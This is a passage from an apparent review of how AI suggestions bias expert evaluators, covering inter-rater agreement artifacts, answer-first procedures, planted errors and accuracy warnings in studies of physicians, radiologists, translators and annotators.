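Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a factual claim in isolation, but needs the rest of the answer to judge its relevance. One patient asked whether the acne drug isotretinoin was like an antibiotic and whether it could harm a baby. In one sentence of their answer, the doctors wrote that the drug treats severe acne that hasn't responded to other treatments. Physicians can easily agree that this is true, but one may consider it useful background while another points out that the patient didn't ask about it. If they rate the whole answer, both can call it relevant, because other sentences deal with antibiotics and pregnancy.

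Sentences are an even worse unit for judging risks that an answer leaves out, because a missing warning isn't in any sentence.

This explanation is plausible, but the measure of agreement may also have produced some of the pattern. The researchers used Randolph's kappa, which for k possible ratings is:

(observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Kappa's correction for chance assumes that raters who guess use every option equally often. Suppose two raters with three options each mark a random 97% of sentences "correct" without reading them, and give the rest other labels. They will agree on about 94% of sentences, which gives a kappa of 0.91.

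The physicians' ratings were similarly lopsided. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average correctness scores for single sentences were 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the doctors' answers. If these scores are roughly the share of favourable ratings, we can calculate how well raters would agree if they gave favourable ratings at the same rates but at random. (The calculation divides the remaining ratings equally between neutral and unfavourable.)

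| | Reported agreement | Agreement with random ratings at the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, whole answers | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Correctness, single sentences | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Relevance, whole answers | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Relevance, single sentences | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Random ratings reproduce both the rise and the fall. The calculation is rough because it uses averages, and it doesn't mean that the physicians were guessing. But physicians who approve of nearly every sentence would be expected to reach an agreement of 0.90 even if they never object to the same one, so the figure is little evidence of whether they could find the mistakes.

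The physicians also rated six answers a second time, and they repeated their correctness ratings 97% of the time for whole answers but only 86% for sentences. Six answers are far too few to settle anything, but the lower figure for sentences is a reason to be cautious about calling sentence ratings more reliable.

Rating by the sentence may also have removed a bias toward longer answers. The doctors' answers, which were the shortest, scored 0.78 for correctness when rated whole and 0.99 when rated by the sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians confused length with accuracy when they rated whole answers. The physicians may instead have marked some short answers down for leaving out something important, which sentence ratings would miss. Without an independent check of the answers, we can't tell which score was more accurate.

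Rating smaller units can also reduce disagreement simply because there are more ratings to average. In *LongEval* (2023), rating summaries of long documents in smaller pieces, such as clauses, reduced the standard deviation between annotators' scores from 18.5 to 6.8. Averaging about seven independent ratings would have the same effect, even if each was no more consistent than the original ratings.

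### Questions written before anyone sees the output

An expert can also set out what a good answer must contain before seeing one. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Schematize* to evaluate software that turns a legal researcher's problem into a schema, a list of facts to extract from every court ruling, such as the outcome and the defendant's age. They worried that experts who judged a finished schema by impression would show confirmation and hindsight bias.

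They recruited seven Polish legal experts and assigned three to each of three problems: drug offences, medical errors and violations of personal rights. Without seeing any schema, the experts wrote an average of about 29 questions each that should be answerable from the extracted facts. A language model then judged whether each schema contained the facts needed to answer each question.

When the software ran on GPT-5.4, its schemas covered 79% of the questions. The same model covered 36% when it wrote a schema in one step, and 64% when it first received the user's answers to clarifying questions. The software did better than every alternative with four of the seven models tested. With the smallest GPT model, it covered only 35%.

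The experts never saw a schema, so it couldn't anchor them. However, an AI had written the clarifying questions, and the researchers showed the experts the resulting dialogue and told them to stay within the scope confirmed there. If something important was missing from the dialogue, the experts' questions would probably omit it too, and the schema's score wouldn't drop for the same omission. The scoring also didn't penalize useless extra facts, and the researchers didn't check the language model's verdicts against human ones.

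Sawczyn and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary review, in which experts rate the schemas directly. We therefore don't know whether their method reduced bias, or whether ordinary review would have ranked a different system first.

The experts' questions differed widely. On average, one expert's list covered only 54% of another's questions, according to the same language model. A hospital using this method would therefore need several doctors to write down what a dose for the septic patient must achieve, and someone else to check the recommended 0.20 against their lists. Like counterfactual annotation, this would record the doctors' views before the recommendation could influence them.

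### Forms that arrive already filled in

Structure offers less protection if the AI fills in the form first. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 people with clinical training to mark the medical terms in hospital notes and match each to one of more than 400,000 standard labels. The paper calls them clinicians, but 14 were third- or fourth-year medical students. The task was structured, with small units, written rules, training with feedback and an answer key.

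In the second stage, most participants received notes in which software had already marked and labelled many terms. The median participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels. Ten participants accepted the label "persistence", in the sense of mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. Some participants also received suggestions that marked the wrong words, and they kept about a third of these. Flags showing the software's confidence made no noticeable difference.

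Participants with suggestions also missed more of the terms that the software had left unmarked. They marked a median of 58% of those terms, compared with 74% for participants without suggestions. Only three people worked without suggestions, but a comparison with the first stage, when nobody had them, supports this finding. Between the stages, the share of these terms marked fell by 12% on average among people who received suggestions and rose by 4% among the others.

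The participants didn't notice the change. One who reported double-checking for unmarked terms had gone from finding 63% of them to 37%. Participants who were better at the task were no less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

Participants with suggestions found slightly more terms overall, because most of the suggestions were right. Suggestions may therefore be worth using if a hospital only wants its notes labelled, but they distort an evaluation of the software, because people who miss the same terms as the software will make it seem more complete than it is.

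*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much showing annotators an AI's suggested labels can inflate the AI's score. Its 410 annotators were crowdworkers, not experts. Five people labelled each quotation from community discussions, for example by the reasons speakers gave for getting vaccinated against COVID-19. A majority of the five applied 40% of GPT-4's labels when annotators worked without suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could see those labels.

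The researchers then treated the majority's labels as the correct answers and graded GPT-4 against them. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels GPT-4 had influenced, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Many of these labels depend on interpretation, so the experiment shows that people moved towards the AI's labels but not that they became less accurate. Experts might also resist the AI's influence more than the crowdworkers did.

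### When raters agree more and are wrong more often

*Thomson* treats high agreement as a goal, on the grounds that inconsistent annotations are unreliable. Raters who contradict each other can't all be correct, but raters can also agree because they share a mistake.

Suppose the right dose for a patient is 0.12, and three doctors would choose 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 on their own. Each then sees the AI's recommended dose and moves halfway towards it.

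| What the doctors saw | Their doses | Highest minus lowest | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI dose | 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.027 |
| An AI dose of 0.20 | 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| An AI dose of 0.12 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.013 |

Showing a panel the AI's dose halves the disagreement among its members, whether the dose is right or wrong. A hospital that measured only disagreement would rate the two panels equally good, even though one panel's error is three times as large as the other's.

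In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) cite a 1993 study in which people labelling grammar agreed on 92.8% of labels when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. They warn that some of the agreement in the second case may be spurious, because both annotators lean towards the same suggestions.

In one experiment, five trained students labelled sentences or corrected existing labels, without knowing whether a person or one of two programs had produced the labels they were correcting. The programs scored 82.3% and 82.1% when measured against the corrected human labels, but 89.2% and 87.9% against corrected versions of their own output. The existing labels influenced the students who checked them, even though the source was hidden.

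A student who hadn't worked on the sentence then compared the versions where they differed, without knowing their sources. These judges preferred the human-based labels in 57% to 64% of disagreements, which suggests that starting from the programs' output had made the labels worse. In the 1993 study, corrected output was instead more accurate than labels made from scratch. Berzak and colleagues also had a second person check the human labels, which may explain the difference. The effect of suggestions on accuracy probably depends on how good they are and what they replace, but researchers couldn't have measured it from agreement alone in either study.

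Agreement also depends on which cases the panel sees. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that experts agreed 93% of the time on texts that several language models had labelled the same way, but 60% of the time on texts where the models differed. Developers could raise a panel's agreement by giving it easier cases, without making anyone less biased.

### Checking against known answers

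To test whether structure reduces bias, researchers need cases with known answers, including some the AI gets wrong. They could randomly assign half of the experts to give an overall impression and half to use a structured form, and show the AI's recommendation to half of each group.

Suppose experts who can't see the AI's wrong answers give those same answers in 10% of cases, with or without the form. Seeing the AI's answers raises this to 40% among experts who give an overall impression and to 25% among those who use the form. The form has halved the AI's influence, from 30 percentage points to 15. The researchers would also have to check cases in which the AI is right, because a form that merely made experts suspicious would lead them to reject good advice.

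Planted errors can give researchers known answers to check raters against, but the errors have to be plausible enough that a rater might accept them. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had professional translators rate translations in which an AI had already marked suspected errors. Agreement between raters was higher with these marks (a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.38 without). To test whether the translators were simply accepting the AI's work, the researchers added errors to some translations and left those errors unmarked. In one example, a sentence about a postponed meeting ended in obvious nonsense about squirrels.

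Translators with AI help marked 71% of these planted errors, compared with 56% without help, so they were clearly still reading the text. However, they scored the damaged version below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% without help. A translator may also notice an obvious error and still accept the AI's opinion on a subtle point of style. With AI help, the translators' scores put a system based on GPT-4 first, and GPT-4 had also marked the errors for them. That system may have been the best, but Zouhar and colleagues regard the result as a sign of bias towards systems that share the helper's underlying model.

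A later biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was right, but nobody knows whether a noradrenaline dose of 0.20 would have been better for the septic patient than 0.10. A hospital could test whether its form helps doctors catch gross errors by planting a dose ten times too high, but that wouldn't show whether the form helps them choose between two plausible doses.

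## What helps when the recommendation cannot be hidden?

A doctor who treats patients with an AI's help has to see its recommendation, and so does a reviewer in an open review. The hospital can still decide when the doctor sees the recommendation and what appears beside it.

### Answering before the AI

The simplest procedure is to have the expert answer before seeing the recommendation. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and said which of 33 findings were present. A real AI system estimated how likely each finding was and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answers.

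The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for those who saw the AI from the start. The AI's influence was clearest near the 60% threshold, where some findings had a triangle and others with almost the same rating did not. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start marked 20% of findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. For those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%.

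Answering first seemed to help when the AI was wrong and to hurt when it was right. The table covers the findings on which radiologists were most likely to agree with one another.

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

On these figures, radiologists give more correct answers when they see the AI's recommendation from the start, as long as the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. But with so few radiologists, the differences could easily be due to chance.

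Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for those who saw the AI from the start and 90% for those who answered first. These figures are a weak measure of skill because only about 7% of the findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%.

The procedure didn't seem to slow the radiologists down. They spent an average of 189 seconds per image when they answered first and 191 when they didn't, although their speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference.

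### Does the first answer become an anchor?

Experts who record an answer before seeing the AI's may anchor on their own answer instead. The radiologists in Fogliato's study changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Answering first therefore removed most of the AI's influence, both helpful and harmful.

The radiologists probably should have deferred to the AI more often. At the end they still disagreed with it on 11% of findings. Since the AI was right on 94% of all findings and the radiologists were right on 90%, the AI must have been right on about 7.5 of those 11 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. The study counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

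This fits the objection but doesn't prove it. The radiologists may not have known that the AI was more accurate than they were. They may also have wanted to avoid the effort of reopening an analysis they thought they had finished. No group studied the X-rays alone without recording an answer, so we can't tell whether the recording itself made the difference.

Experts don't always keep to their first answers this firmly. The ear clinicians described earlier also made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but they adopted its answer in 79% of disagreements. However, they had only one diagnosis per image to reconsider, while the veterinary radiologists had 33.

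The objection matters less if the hospital is only evaluating the AI, because it can use the dose the reviewer first chose for the septic patient even if she never revises it. But if she is treating a patient, sticking with a worse dose could do harm.

### Physician first or AI first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two orders, in a larger trial. Seventy American physicians diagnosed up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first wrote their own answers using ordinary reference sources, then pasted them into the AI along with the case. The AI could also show both groups how its reasoning compared with theirs.

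Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave the AI-first group an average of 85% and the physician-first group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). The physician-first group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the physician-first group, a statistically significant difference.

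The physicians who answered first were willing to change their minds. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. They may still have stuck too closely to their first answers, which would explain why the AI-first group did better. But the AI scored 87% on its own, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would have raised their scores. Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show whether answering first protects physicians when the AI is wrong.

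The researchers also found signs that the AI anchored on the physicians. They had told it to ignore the physician's answer, but in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician answered first and 3% of the time when the AI did. The 3% is surprisingly low, because physicians in that group could see the AI's list before they answered. An AI that repeats a physician's mistake gives the physician false confirmation. A hospital can prevent this by giving the AI the case without the physician's answer.

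Answering first took longer here (688 seconds per case compared with 631), but the difference could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

### Practising without the AI

Experts might resist an AI's mistakes better if they first judged a series of cases alone. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this idea in the last of three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, though none of their participants were experts. The first experiment used 169 psychology students, and the other two used 199 and 197 people recruited online.

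Participants looked at pictures of dark and light "cells" and diagnosed an invented disease by deciding which colour was more common. A fictitious AI gave correct advice except on pictures with a 40/60 split of the colours, where it was always wrong. In the first experiment, people who saw its advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten 40/60 pictures, compared with 0.7 for people working alone. In the second, people who had used the AI still misclassified 18% of such pictures after the researchers switched it off, compared with 5% for people who had never used it.

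In the third experiment, everyone worked both with and without the AI, and the researchers varied the order.

| Order | Misleading pictures misclassified in the first phase | In the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

Classifying 40 pictures alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. They misclassified as many misleading pictures as people who had started with the AI, even though they had shown that they could do the task and about 81% of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

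Once the AI was on, participants saw its advice together with the picture, so this isn't evidence against having people answer each case before seeing the advice.

The people who began with the AI kept making its mistakes when they worked alone, which suggests a different danger for a hospital. If a reviewer sees the AI's dose after each patient, what she learns from it may affect her "unaided" dose for the next one. The hospital can avoid this by collecting every reviewer's own doses for all the patients before showing any of the AI's. Intensive-care doctors may be less likely to pick up an AI's habits than lay people diagnosing an invented disease, but the precaution takes little effort.

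### Arguments for both answers

People who know that an AI is usually right may look mainly for evidence that it is right this time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two remedies in *Confirmation bias*, part of research on how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. Participants had little or no expertise in most of the subjects and knew that the AI was right most of the time. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI answered 75% of them correctly.

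In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, covering medicine, two areas of law and an invented language called Lojban. They first guessed alone, then questioned a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them read arguments the AI had written for both answers.

Participants' final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but they did not improve significantly more from first guess to final answer when they had the arguments. Neither group did better than the AI alone. But when the AI's original answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right significantly more often. Those cases made up a quarter of the questions, so even a 16-point gain on them would raise overall accuracy by only four points, which is hard to detect. The researchers hadn't planned to analyze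 these questions separately, so the result needs repeating.

The arguments seem to have made people trust the AI less in general. Someone who started at 50% and moved towards the AI's answer by the average amount would have ended up 83% sure of it without the arguments and 74% sure with them. Recchia and colleagues found no significant evidence that the arguments made people better at telling when the AI was right. Because the AI was usually right, the lower trust made participants' stated probabilities less accurate overall.

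Showing several possibilities without arguing for them may backfire. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade-press article, describes an experiment in which radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses followed wrong advice more often than those who saw the AI's usual output or its step-by-step reasoning. The article suggests that a list draws attention away from anything not on it. Arguments for two doses of noradrenaline could likewise distract a reviewer from a bleeding patient's need for blood.

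In Recchia's second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received an AI-written list of points to check. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. The lists may have been poor, since experts judged only about 40% of the points likely to help.

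Another ten people did the research without ever seeing the AI's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answers, while the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but seeing the AI's answers may have lowered the best researchers' scores and raised those of the worst.

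Participants also became surer of the AI's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Suppose an unbiased person starts out 75% sure of every answer from an AI that is right 75% of the time. If research raises her confidence to 85% on average when the AI is right, it should lower it to 45% when the AI is wrong, because her average confidence should stay at 75%. Confidence that rises in both cases suggests people are giving too much weight to evidence in the AI's favour. They may also have trusted the AI too little before the research, or found websites that made the same mistakes.

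### Warnings about accuracy

A hospital could instead tell doctors how reliable the AI is, in general and on the case in front of them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

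One group of physicians saw the recommendations along with ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) and a warning specific to each case. The warning consisted of a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. The researchers produced the rating by averaging the verdicts of three language models from different families. A control group saw only the recommendations. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and the group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

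Qazi and colleagues call the benchmark figure an "anchoring cue", so they were using one anchor to counter another. Unlike a roll of the dice, the figure is real information about the AI, but it can mislead if the benchmark cases are easier than the physician's own. In the trial, the AI was wrong in half of the cases, so any benchmark figure above 50% overstated how far physicians should trust the AI. The physicians received both cues together, so the result doesn't show which one helped.

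The traffic light may also work less well in practice. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. A red light is then correct 89% of the time if half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, but only 30% of the time if one in twenty is wrong, and doctors may then learn to ignore it.

Other language models may be better at spotting errors planted by researchers than mistakes an AI makes by itself. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and would then show a green light beside a wrong answer. Even if the light worked well, it would be a poor choice for a panel evaluating an AI, because reviewers' ratings would partly reflect the outputs of three other AI systems.

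### What busy doctors will accept

Doctors may not use a procedure that slows them down. Bach and colleagues observed Danish eye doctors who usually looked at ten images per patient. The AI had labelled an image green if it found no signs of diabetic eye disease. The doctors spent about 15 seconds on an image, but only about five if all of the patient's images were green, so the labels saved roughly 100 seconds for a patient with ten green images.

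The researchers showed six eye doctors a prototype that combined three strategies. It hid the AI's labels until the doctor had made her own assessment, which the researchers call "hear the story first". If she found something abnormal, she had to write down her reasons before seeing the AI's result ("decision justification"). If she found nothing abnormal and the AI did, the prototype showed her the AI's findings so that she could look again ("consider the opposite").

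Three of the doctors expected the strategies to make diagnoses more accurate but slower, while the other three didn't think their diagnoses could get more accurate. Four thought "consider the opposite" would help most to avoid missing something. Writing down reasons was less popular, partly because doctors already describe abnormalities in the patient's record. One doctor compared being corrected by this AI to an executive being lectured by a janitor. All six thought the strategies could help train beginners. The study collected only opinions, so we can't tell from it which doctors were right about accuracy.

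The prototype's version of "consider the opposite" protects a doctor from overlooking something the AI has found, but it doesn't prompt her to look for reasons the AI might be wrong. When neither finds anything, the program shows her that the AI found nothing either, which could reassure her when both have missed something. One doctor recalled a large tumour in an image that the AI, which wasn't built to detect tumours, had labelled green.

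The doctors' worry about time seems to conflict with Fogliato's result because the two groups used AI differently. Fogliato's radiologists had to go through 33 findings whether or not they had seen the AI's output. The Danish doctors used the green labels to decide where they could look less carefully, so they would lose the time this saved if they had to judge every image first. The order may also have legal consequences. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) describes research suggesting that jurors' views of who is responsible for a diagnostic error can depend on whether a radiologist using AI reads the images once or twice.

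Bach and colleagues suggest using such strategies only some of the time. If the hospital hid the labels for one patient in ten, an extra 100 seconds for each of those patients would average ten seconds across all patients. If it chose those patients at random, it could also measure how much the AI's labels were changing doctors' diagnoses, by comparing the doctors' first assessments of those patients with their assessments of everyone else.
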